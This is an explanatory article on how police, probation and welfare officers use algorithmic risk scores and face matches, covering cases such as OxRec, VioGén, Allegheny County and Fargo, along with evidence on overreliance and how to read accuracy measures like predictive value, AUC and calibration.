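# Explaining risk scores to officers: accuracy, explainability and overreliance in enforcement decision support

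## What is a risk score, and what does an officer do with it?

A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely an event is, such as a new arrest within two years or another assault on the same victim. The software that produces it is a decision-support tool, meaning that it supplies a score or recommendation and an officer makes the decision. This works only if the officer notices when the score is wrong. Much of the research on these tools is about whether officers do notice, and whether an explanation next to the score helps them or makes them trust the score too readily.

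Enforcement here covers four services. Police officers use risk scores when they decide on bail, on protection for a victim or on where to patrol. Probation officers use them when they advise a court, border officers when they choose whom to check, and tax and benefit inspectors when they pick files to examine for fraud. Algorithms played a part in two Dutch scandals over fraud inspection, one involving childcare benefits and the other student grants, where the agency DUO discriminated indirectly. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, cites both scandals to explain why it began supervising algorithms.

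### From record to decision

The Inspectorate's first case was OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool), which the Dutch probation service used to estimate reoffending. It is a good tool to follow from start to finish because its workings and failures are public.

Developers start from past records of people whose characteristics they know and whose later offences, if any, appeared in official files. OxRec's developers, at Oxford University, used a large Swedish dataset. The prisoner records in it were 16 to 24 years old when the Inspectorate reported, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

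Developers train the model to predict a particular outcome. OxRec predicts two, any reoffending and violent reoffending, each within one and two years. A model can learn only from recorded events, and Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, point out that the chance of a crime coming to police attention varies with race, sex and age. A model trained on arrests therefore predicts arrests and reproduces any unevenness in how police made them.

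To score a client, the probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as age, sex, previous offences, education and health. Each question has its own weight. The software adds up the results and gives a probability between 0 and 100%, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*.

The probability over two years then falls into a band. For reoffending of any kind, 0–29% counts as low, 30–49% as medium and 50% or more as high. For violent reoffending, the bands are 0–9%, 10–29% and 30% or more. A man with a 30% chance of each is therefore medium risk for any reoffending and high risk for violent reoffending. If the percentages are right, seven in ten people with a 30% chance of violent reoffending will commit no violent offence in those two years, even though the screen shows them as high risk.

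The officer sees the percentages and the bands. By then she should have finished a wider investigation, with interviews, references and judicial records, so that she can compare the tool's estimate with her own. She may discuss the case with colleagues. Then she makes the final risk assessment herself and writes a report explaining where her assessment differs from the tool's. The OxRec results go into an appendix, which the client, the prosecutor and the judge receive. The judge decides the sentence.

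That is the official procedure, and according to the register entry, meaningful human intervention always takes place. The Inspectorate was less sure, because its investigators found that the service sometimes encouraged staff to adopt the tool's result, and that an internal podcast described an officer's judgement without OxRec as no better than a coin toss. Staff also learned too little about the tool to tell when a result was less reliable. The investigators did not study how much the scores had changed the advice, so the size of the effect on clients is unknown.

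The Inspectorate did find a more serious problem than undue deference, which was that the probation service's own software for applying the published formula contained three defects. OxRec had not produced a correct prediction since its introduction in 2018. The Inspectorate estimated from computer simulations that about 21% of cases would have landed in a different band, usually a higher one, had the software worked as intended. If that share held across the roughly 44,000 uses a year that NL Times reports, about 9,000 results a year carried the wrong band. One cause was that the software applied the formula for prisoners to suspects and the formula for suspects to prisoners. Seena Fazel, one of the original developers, told NL Times that the errors arose in the local system and that his team had no part in it. The probation organisations paused OxRec on 12 February 2026.

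### Persons, victims, places and faces

OxRec scores people on what they may do. Durham Constabulary's HART, an early British example, did the same to help with decisions about police bail.

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will assault her again, as El País explains in *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). Officers fill in a questionnaire using the victim's account, police information, and information from relatives and other professionals. The result is one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. At "extreme", the police must guard the woman around the clock, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). Errors have different consequences than they do with OxRec, because a score that is too high for an offender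 may lead to him losing some liberty, while a score that is too low for a victim may leave her without protection.

Most cases an officer handles in VioGén are rated low, and few reach the upper levels. According to official figures in Europa Press' *Más de 5.100 mujeres víctimas de violencia machista en Málaga* (2026), 4,618 of the 5,186 active cases in the province of Málaga were rated low at the end of September 2026, 528 medium, 39 high and one extreme. Since 2025 the police protocol has also included a separate label, "special relevance", for cases with certain combinations of warning signs. El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026) reports 456 such cases in the province.

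VioGén held 107,000 active cases in September 2026, up from 55,000 in 2018, and police have made almost nine million assessments with it, as RTVE reported in *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The second version of the system has run since January 2025. A new predictive model is meant to include attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, economic control and digital harassment, among other signs, but ministry sources told RTVE in December 2026 that it was still in development. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will put it into service. Some current indicators will probably be dropped, since their statistical weight fades over time. Juan José López Ossorio, who heads prevention and studies of gender violence at the ministry's security department, told El País that his team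 had always recalibrated the tool but that this revision would be a notable change. The Inspectorate found that the Dutch probation service lacked regular checks of this kind.

Tools that score places, such as the well-known commercial product PredPol, use records of past crimes to map where to expect the next ones, and a commander decides where to send patrols. Crime forecasting remains among the most popular uses of AI in policing, although Jorgensen and colleagues report that evaluations of such tools, including PredPol, have not shown that they prevent crime. The researchers doubt the "real-time" versions in particular, because a finer map has fewer recorded crimes in each square to forecast from. Long-standing hotspots of violence are easier to find, using police, hospital and ambulance data together.

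A face-match score measures how alike two images are, such as a passer-by on camera and a photograph on a watchlist. It is not strictly a risk score, because it doesn't forecast anything, but it belongs here because the officer must likewise decide whether to act on an alert from software. British police use facial recognition both live in the street and afterwards on recorded images.

People do not find these four uses equally acceptable. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics for a day, and asked mixed groups to rate policing tools as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All four groups that returned a sheet on scoring offenders rated it unacceptable. They objected to the premise of scoring offenders, so better software would not have resolved their objection. Three groups rated predicting who will become a victim as medium risk,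 and two rated it unacceptable. Every group that rated crime maps or live facial recognition chose medium. The organisers had recruited mostly through a network that works on racial disparities, so the ratings do not represent police opinion in general.

### Knowing the tool and knowing the case

How much an officer can find out about a score depends first on whether the model is interpretable or a black box. A person can read and follow the whole calculation of an interpretable model, such as a points table. A black-box model's calculation is too complex to follow or is kept secret, so even a simple formula is a black box if the vendor refuses to publish it. OxRec is interpretable. The Inspectorate judged its workings public and relatively simple, yet the software defects went unnoticed for years. People could check the formula but could not see that the probation service's computers were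 running something else.

A black-box model's output has to be explained by a separate method after the model has produced it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), from Europol's Innovation Lab, describes two families of method. One repeatedly changes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The other uses the model's internal values to trace an output back to the input. In the paper's example, a model mistakes a picture of a banana for a handgun, and the method colours the parts of the image that may account for the mistake.

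A global explanation describes how the model works as a whole, for instance which of the 13 questions carry the most weight. A local explanation describes how the model produced one output, for example that age and earlier convictions account for most of this man's 41% score. If the model is a points table, the officer can work out the local explanation from the global one by arithmetic. If it is a black box, she needs another method, and she has to trust that the method describes what the model computed.

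Transparency about the tool is a separate matter. It means documenting what data the developers used, how they tested the model, what it is for and how often it errs. The OxRec register entry is an example. Zocholl and colleagues note that such documentation gives fundamental information about a system but does not cover individual decisions. Explaining why one man scored 41% also does not show how often people with that score reoffend.

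### Measuring reliance

Whether an officer uses a tool well comes down to what she does when it is right and what she does when it is wrong. Two ratios capture this:

- Overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Many evaluations instead report measures such as how much users trust the tool or how often they agree with it. To see the problem with this, suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on ten files and is right on eight. Three officers handle the same ten files.

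| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 8) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement with the tool | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Overreliance | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Correct final decisions | 10 | 6 | 8 |

A and B agree with the tool equally often, but A catches both of its errors, while B misses both and rejects two good recommendations. C follows every recommendation and still makes more correct decisions than B. A trust questionnaire would not show these differences either. A and B might both rate their trust in the tool at four out of five, while C might rate hers at two and follow it anyway because her supervisor expects it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, stresses the difference between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance,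 which is behaviour.

If an officer has already reached the wrong conclusion and keeps it after seeing wrong advice that matches it, this is counted as overreliance under the two ratios, although the advice changed nothing. 20 of the 22 studies therefore asked for a decision, showed the advice, and asked again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to look only at those in which the first decision and the advice conflict, and to measure how often people who were wrong switch to right advice and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. Ten of the 22 studies adopted this approach.

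All of these measures require knowing the right answer, which is often impossible in the field. If the police guard a woman and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high, or the protection may have worked. A single outcome also can't show that a probability was wrong, since three in ten people with a 30% score are expected to reoffend. Researchers therefore study reliance mostly in experiments, using files whose outcomes they know. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often online crowd workers, so the results may not apply to police officers.

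### Three senses of overconfidence

Researchers use "overconfidence" for three different faults. One is that a model's probabilities are too extreme. For example, the event might occur in only 70% of the cases the model puts at 90%, and in 15% of those it puts at 5%. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a statistician can detect it without studying officers. It differs from bias, in which the errors run mainly in one direction. When OxRec's faulty software put someone in the wrong band, for instance, the band was usually too low.

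An officer can also be too sure of the tool. The coin-toss remark in the probation service's podcast encourages this, because it lowers an officer's opinion of her own judgement without giving her grounds to believe the score. This kind of overconfidence is a belief about the tool, and it leads to overreliance, which is following the tool's advice when it is wrong.

An officer can also be too sure of her final decision, whether or not she followed the tool. Officer B, who got six files right out of ten, might well report being 90% certain of each. Researchers detect this by comparing stated certainty with the share of correct decisions. Eight of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked participants how confident they were, but a confidence rating alone does not show whether they relied on the tool appropriately. B may even be certain because she overruled the software, in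 which case a warning that the tool makes mistakes would only make her surer.

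## How often do officers follow a wrong score?

Police records seldom show which scores were wrong, so it is much easier to count how often officers leave a score unchanged. The best-known count comes from Spain's VioGén, and critics cite it as evidence that the police have let software make the decision.

### The 95% figure for VioGén

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a foundation that had offered the Interior Ministry a free internal one, gives the same figure. Both may well rely on the same measurement, which would then be more than a decade old and predate the current version of the system. Official counts, such as the one for Málaga, give the number of cases at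 each risk level but not how many of those levels officers changed.

Eticas concluded that the decision is being left to an algorithm, because a woman's protection depends on her risk level. According to its summary in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the level in only 5% of cases, and do so less often when they feel overworked.

An acceptance rate of 95% can show overreliance only when combined with an error rate. Suppose VioGén rates the risk to 1,000 women and officers change 50 of the levels. If those 50 were the only wrong levels and officers corrected them all, overreliance is zero. If 200 were wrong, officers corrected at most 50, so they followed at least 150 wrong levels and overreliance is at least 75%. VioGén's error rate is hard to establish because police protection affects whether the predicted violence happens.

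The figure has two other weaknesses. AlgorithmWatch describes officers as able to raise the score. If they cannot lower it, a score that is too high counts as accepted even when the officer disagrees with it. Officers also fill in the questionnaire that produces the score. An officer who senses danger can answer "yes" to a question about controlling behaviour when the answer is unclear, which raises the score without an override that an auditor could count.

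A wrong low score can leave a woman without the protection she needs. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself. Whether this was overreliance depends on what the officers knew that pointed to a higher risk, since some women will be attacked even in a group whose risk really is low. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

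### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Better evidence comes from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault showed them wrong scores while they were making real decisions. No ethics board would let a researcher do this on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how the staff responded, using 11,802 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect.

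The staff answer a hotline and decide whether to investigate each report. From August 2016 a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that the authorities would remove a child from the home and that someone would call about the same child again. When the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen also displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

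The errors occurred because some database queries wrongly returned zero, which could leave parts of a family's history out of the calculation. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to study.

Besides the score, workers had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which held hundreds of items on matters such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. Those records stayed correct while the tool was miscounting them. The tool did not explain its score or list the inputs it had used.

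Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those where the label appeared by mistake. They overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general, but still followed most of the wrong ones. Not all of that 57% is overreliance, because a family just below the threshold may well have deserved a visit anyway.

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. For cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

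Scores that were too high had less of this effect, and workers noticeably discounted them only in the top band. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention the reverse pattern in Maryland courts, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Which errors people catch may depend on which they fear most. A hotline worker has more reason to fear leaving a child in danger than ordering an unnecessary visit.

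The hotline workers had good grounds for overriding the low scores. When social workers visited the families in the 11–15 band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The decision to open a case is another professional's judgement and does not prove that a child was in danger.

The workers took the tool into account. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. They could depart from a wrong score without recognising that it was wrong, because they were reading the records that the tool was supposed to use, and a decision based on those records would tend to agree with the correct score. They appear never to have discovered the fault.

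The result is encouraging, but police forces should be careful about applying it to their officers. Many of the errors were small, and the workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The researchers also studied only past decisions, so they could not test which feature of the hotline's procedure had protected the families.

### False output in Birmingham and Fargo

In two recent police failures, both involving software output other than a risk score, police passed along a false lead without making a check that was available to them.

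In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on events at sports grounds, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. The force's intelligence manager had earlier asked Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, when Maccabi last played in Britain, and it returned a match against West Ham that never took place.

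Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described in a letter to Parliament how the answer was passed on. The search took place on 5 September, and the intelligence manager emailed the result that day to the "silver" commander, who was drawing up the tactical plan and noted it there. On 17 September the manager briefed it to the first meeting of the "gold" group, which sets strategy. It was then included in the 23 October document for the advisory group. Nobody caught the error in those almost seven weeks, though a list of past fixtures would have exposed it.

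The force skipped validation by its own intelligence staff. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that some of the material in the October document had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that the force failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information, including false information from AI.

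The invented match alone did not cause the ban. According to Cooke, the police did not mention it in their spoken briefings before the advisory group made its decision on 16 October. The committee found other AI-derived material in a letter of 10 October, in which the force described disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before and claimed that people had been thrown into the river. Dutch police told Cooke about one such incident, in which the victim was a Maccabi supporter. It is uncertain how much the AI material contributed to the ban, because the force also had genuine intelligence that the match was high-risk.

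Guildford told the committee on 6 January 2026 that his force did not use AI. He said he learned of the Copilot search three days later. The committee found that the use was unauthorised and that staff had not at first disclosed it to him. A senior officer who does not know that a claim came from a chatbot has less reason to question it. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford and four others. It alleges that one staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has made no findings yet.

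In the second failure, police jailed an innocent woman. Someone had used fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, in April and May 2025. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through face-matching software, which returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a possible lead, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Police arrested her on 14 July. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, partly over unrelated probation violations, before she was transferred to North Dakota. Her lawyer there produced bank records supporting her claim that she had been in Tennessee during the frauds. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed that the charges should be dismissed, and she left jail around Christmas Eve.

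Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures, their police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He pointed out that the person using a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match would therefore have identified only the face on the card, not the woman at the counter. The detectives failed to check which image West Fargo had searched with and then compare Lipps with the woman in the bank footage.

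A court would have to decide whether the detectives skipped more than that. Lipps's complaint alleges that the lead detective sought a warrant without corroborating the match, although no bank witness had identified her and no record placed her in North Dakota (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). FOX 9 reports a further allegation, that a West Fargo investigator reviewed the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. The city and the detective deny that they relied on the match alone. They concede that Fargo's police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). The department at first maintained that it used the right safeguards. About a week later, Zibolski apologised and announced new rules (MPR News, *Fargo police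 chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Lipps's case among others, so it was not isolated. We can't work out from the list how often officers follow a false match, because we would also need to know how many false matches officers looked into and dropped.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

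Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, is one of the two main explanations for why officers follow wrong scores. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations that use algorithmic advice, describes it as a mental shortcut that also makes it easier for people to assign responsibility for the outcome to the system. The bias can lead an officer to fail to act because the software raised no alarm, or to act on a false alarm despite evidence against it.

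Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control rooms. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in such settings there is usually a fact to discover, such as a failed engine. A risk score is a forecast, and studies of forecasting have more often found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Automation bias research may therefore overstate how readily a probation officer follows a risk score.

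The other explanation is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. An officer with automation bias would accept a high score even for a man she had thought harmless, while one who adheres selectively would accept it only if she had already thought him dangerous.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested both explanations. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from another source that the prediction might be wrong. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also tested the effect of stereotypes. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that fitted a stereotype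 about the person's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

Only the third experiment used civil servants. The 1,345 participants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination by algorithms. This explanation is plausible but was offered after the fact, and the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. The test for automation bias was also narrow. It measured only whether people deferred more to software than to an expert, so it would not have detected participants who deferred too much to both.

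Some evidence of selective adherence comes from practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, though the judges may have known things about those defendants that the tool did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for a similar racial difference in Allegheny County and found none that would have widened existing disparities. In an experiment with Dutch police officers, Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

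Selective adherence does not make an officer's decisions more accurate. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 files and is wrong on 100, while the officer, judging alone, would be wrong on 200. If she follows the tool only when it agrees with her, she makes the same decisions she would have made without it and is still wrong on 200, but she is more confident in those decisions.

Disagreement between the officer and the tool could still be useful, because a supervisor can review every file on which they differ. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 20 files, and the review will cover all the other errors. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both might be wrong on 80 files, and nobody will review those because the officer and the tool agree.

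In policing, officers and risk tools are likely to share mistakes. A model trained on arrests learns from officers' decisions, and an officer in the same force has learned from much the same decisions. If police have stopped young men in one district more than their offending justified, the tool will overrate those men's risk, and the officer may find its scores convincing. She will then correct the tool's errors when they surprise her, but not when they match her experience.

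Cooke's account of West Midlands Police fits this explanation better than blind trust in software does. He concluded that confirmation bias about the Maccabi supporters had influenced the force's assessment. The force also exaggerated material from the Dutch police in the same direction, so Copilot was only one source of false claims that fitted what officers already expected. The explanation does not cover the invented West Ham match, which contained nothing about the supporters' behaviour and which the force seems simply not to have checked.

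### What decides which pattern appears

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had information that did not pass through the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason the workers caught so many errors. VioGén officers have less independent information. If a frightened woman plays down the violence, her account may mislead both the officer and the software. In Fargo, the bank footage and Lipps's own bank records were independent of the software, but they helped her only after somebody looked at them.

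Officers need time to check a score, so workload may affect how often they follow a wrong one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, and *Computer Says No* reports that a lighter mental load reduces automation bias. Eticas's finding that overworked officers raise VioGén's risk level even less often is consistent with this, though Eticas cautions that its sample was not representative. Overworked officers may also fall back on their first impressions, in which case workload would lead to selective adherence instead.

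Accountability can reduce or increase overreliance on a score. According to *Computer Says No*, people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information. That holds if they must answer for every decision. If a service requires a justification only when officers depart from the score, an officer who does so takes on a risk of blame that she could avoid by following the score and citing it. Allegheny County required workers to get a supervisor's approval before overriding the mandatory label, and they still overrode it in a third of cases. Such a requirement therefore need not stop staff who have good reasons to override, although nobody knows how many more labels they would have overridden without it.

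People who repeatedly see software make the same mistake rely on it less, but this helps only if they can tell that mistake from the cases it gets right. Dutch probation officers had years of practice with OxRec but learned too little about it to know when its results were less reliable. The Allegheny workers' experience began before the tool, when they spent years judging families from the raw records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who joined later, without that practice, would catch the same errors.

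## What should a tool disclose about its accuracy?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could depart from a wrong score because they had learned to judge families without one. Officers without that practice need another way to know when to doubt a tool. The obvious way is for the service to disclose how often the tool is wrong, but this helps only if it discloses the right figures. Overall accuracy, the most familiar figure, is of little use to an officer.

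### Why a single figure misleads

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 (5%) will commit a violent offence within two years. It flags 70% of those 500 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 9,500.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 1,900 | 2,250 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 7,600 | 7,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Out of 10,000 people, the tool is right about 350 it flags and 7,600 it doesn't, so its accuracy is 79.5%. If the service flagged nobody, it would be right about 9,500 people, an accuracy of 95%, but it would find no offenders. Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, and when an event is rare, most correct answers are predictions that it won't happen.

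An officer assessing a flagged person needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who will offend. In this example, it is 350 out of 2,250, or 15.6%. If she knows only that the tool is "80% accurate", she may well put the person's risk at 80%, about five times too high.

A flagged person is three times as likely to offend as the average person in the group, and only 1.9% of unflagged people offend. A flag could justify reading the person's file more closely, but it would be a poor reason to detain them, because a service that detained everyone with a flag would detain more than five non-offenders for each offender.

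The positive predictive value also changes with the base rate, the share of scored people for whom the predicted event occurs. In *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the Ministry of Justice's tools on 81,258 people who began a period under probation supervision in England and Wales in late 2018. Within two years, 45% had a proven reoffence, but only 2.1% had one that the ministry classes as serious. If the invented tool kept its 70% and 20% rates, its positive predictive value would be 74% at a base rate of 45% and 7% at a base rate of 2.1%. A service that buys a tool therefore can't reuse the supplier's figure unless its own base rate is similar to the one behind that figure.

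The 5% in the example is realistic for serious violence. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) studied 274,811 people and report rates of 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women. Although they had more than 1,500 variables for building models, they stress that nobody can predict such an offence with high certainty and that one can only say the risk is higher for some people than for others.

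### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the people who will offend, what share does the tool flag? | 70% |
| False-positive rate | Of the people who will not offend, what share does it flag? | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the people it flags, what share will offend? | 15.6% |
| AUC | If we draw one offender and one non-offender at random, how often does the offender have the higher score? | 0.75 |
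| Calibration | Of the people to whom the tool gives 15%, do about 15% offend? | Needs a tool that states probabilities |

Sensitivity matters most to a commander who worries about missed victims, while the false-positive rate matters most to people who have done nothing and don't want police attention. AUC (area under the curve) is mainly useful for comparing tools. It runs from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1, which is perfect ranking. When an offender and a non-offender are paired at random, the invented tool flags only the offender in 56% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8). It treats both people alike in another 38%, and each of those pairs counts as half a success, so the AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

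An AUC of 0.75 is high for the field. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, call anything from 0.71 "strong" and note that most criminal justice tools score between 0.60 and 0.70. Yet five out of six people the invented tool flags will not offend. An officer never has to pick the offender out of a pair, so she can't learn from an AUC what a flag means in the case she is handling.

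The verbal labels are not standard either. An AUC of 0.592 is "weak" on the scale Lovins and Magnuson use, but Craik and colleagues would call the same value "moderate" for their version of the statistic, which also allows for people who leave the study early. A disclosure should therefore give the number next to the label.

Calibration is separate from ranking. If a developer doubled every probability in a tool whose scores ran from 1% to 40%, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. A tool that gave all 10,000 people in the example a 5% risk would be calibrated but useless for ranking them. Craik and colleagues studied a tool that predicts further offences involving indecent images of children. They rated its ranking excellent but found that it substantially underestimated how many men would reoffend. An officer could have trusted it to decide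 whom to visit first, but not to estimate how likely any of the men was to reoffend.

### How accurate are the tools now in use?

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table that many American courts use before trial. In Multnomah County, Oregon, staff complete it from criminal records, and judges use the result to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whether to release them. Lovins and Magnuson checked it against the records of 7,077 people whose cases had closed. The PSA's AUC for predicting a new arrest was 0.658.

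The results by band are easier to use. In the lowest of the six bands, 7.5% of people had a new arrest before their case closed. The share rose to 15.7%, 19.1%, 25.9%, 30.1% and 32.4% in the higher bands. The tool does sort people by risk, but about two in three people in the top band had no new arrest, and the rates in the top two bands barely differ.

PATTERN, which the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses, has higher accuracy figures. In its 2024 review, NIJ, the research institute of the US Justice Department, reported AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776, close to the 0.76 to 0.78 it had found for the previous year's cohort. The department was reviewing its own tool, so an outside check is especially useful. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) carried out the first outside check, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, and also found PATTERN highly predictive.

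| Tool | People scored | Predicted outcome | AUC or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA (Lovins and Magnuson) | People booked into jail in Multnomah County | New arrest before the case closes | 0.658 |
| PATTERN (NIJ, 2024 review) | People in US federal prisons | General or violent recidivism within one, two or three years | 0.745–0.776 |
| OGRS3 (Craik and colleagues) | People starting probation supervision in England and Wales | Proven reoffence within two years | 0.736 |

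These figures do not show that PATTERN is the better-built tool, because the outcomes and periods differ and because ranking people is easier when their records vary more. OGRS3, for example, was the general reoffending tool in use in England and Wales when Craik and colleagues tested it. The same formula scored 0.736 for everyone but 0.711 for the people who had also had a full needs assessment, a group with more prolific or serious offending.

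An overall accuracy figure can also hide lower accuracy for some groups. In Multnomah County, the PSA's AUC for new arrests fell to 0.592 among people facing felony charges, so the tool performs worse for a judge who handles only felonies than the overall figure suggests. The AUC was 0.646 for white defendants, 0.627 for Black defendants and 0.677 for Hispanic defendants. Craik and colleagues found that OGRS3 also ranked Black people and people of mixed ethnicity by risk less accurately than white and Asian people, and was weaker for people with likely learning disabilities.

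A tool can have a similar AUC across groups and still make different errors for each. The PSA includes a yes-or-no flag for violence, which Multnomah's courts record but do not show to judges. Of the people with the flag, 10.1% were later arrested for a violent offence, against 5.8% of the rest. But only about 49 of the some 430 people arrested for a violent offence had the flag, a sensitivity of 11%. The flag's AUC of 0.524 is barely above chance.

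The AUC was close to 0.5 for every racial group that Lovins and Magnuson tested. They do not report false-positive rates, but we can calculate them from their counts. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the flag wrongly marked about 12% of Black defendants, 8% of white defendants and 5% of Hispanic defendants. Among flagged defendants, 16.8% of Black defendants and 6.6% of white defendants were later arrested for violence. A critic could rightly use the false-positive rates to call the flag unfair to Black defendants, and a vendor could rightly use the arrest rates among flagged defendants to call it more reliable for them. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and positive predictive value in every group, so a service that publishes only one of these measures is choosing which disparity to show.

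### What arrest records leave out

All these results measure accuracy against official records. In Multnomah County the outcome was a jail booking after a new arrest, whether or not a court later convicted the person. If Angela Lipps had been in such a dataset, her mistaken arrest over the Fargo bank frauds would have counted as an offence. OGRS3 predicts convictions and formal cautions. Using those outcomes avoids most such mistakes but misses more of the crimes people committed. Craik and colleagues list this among the limits of their study.

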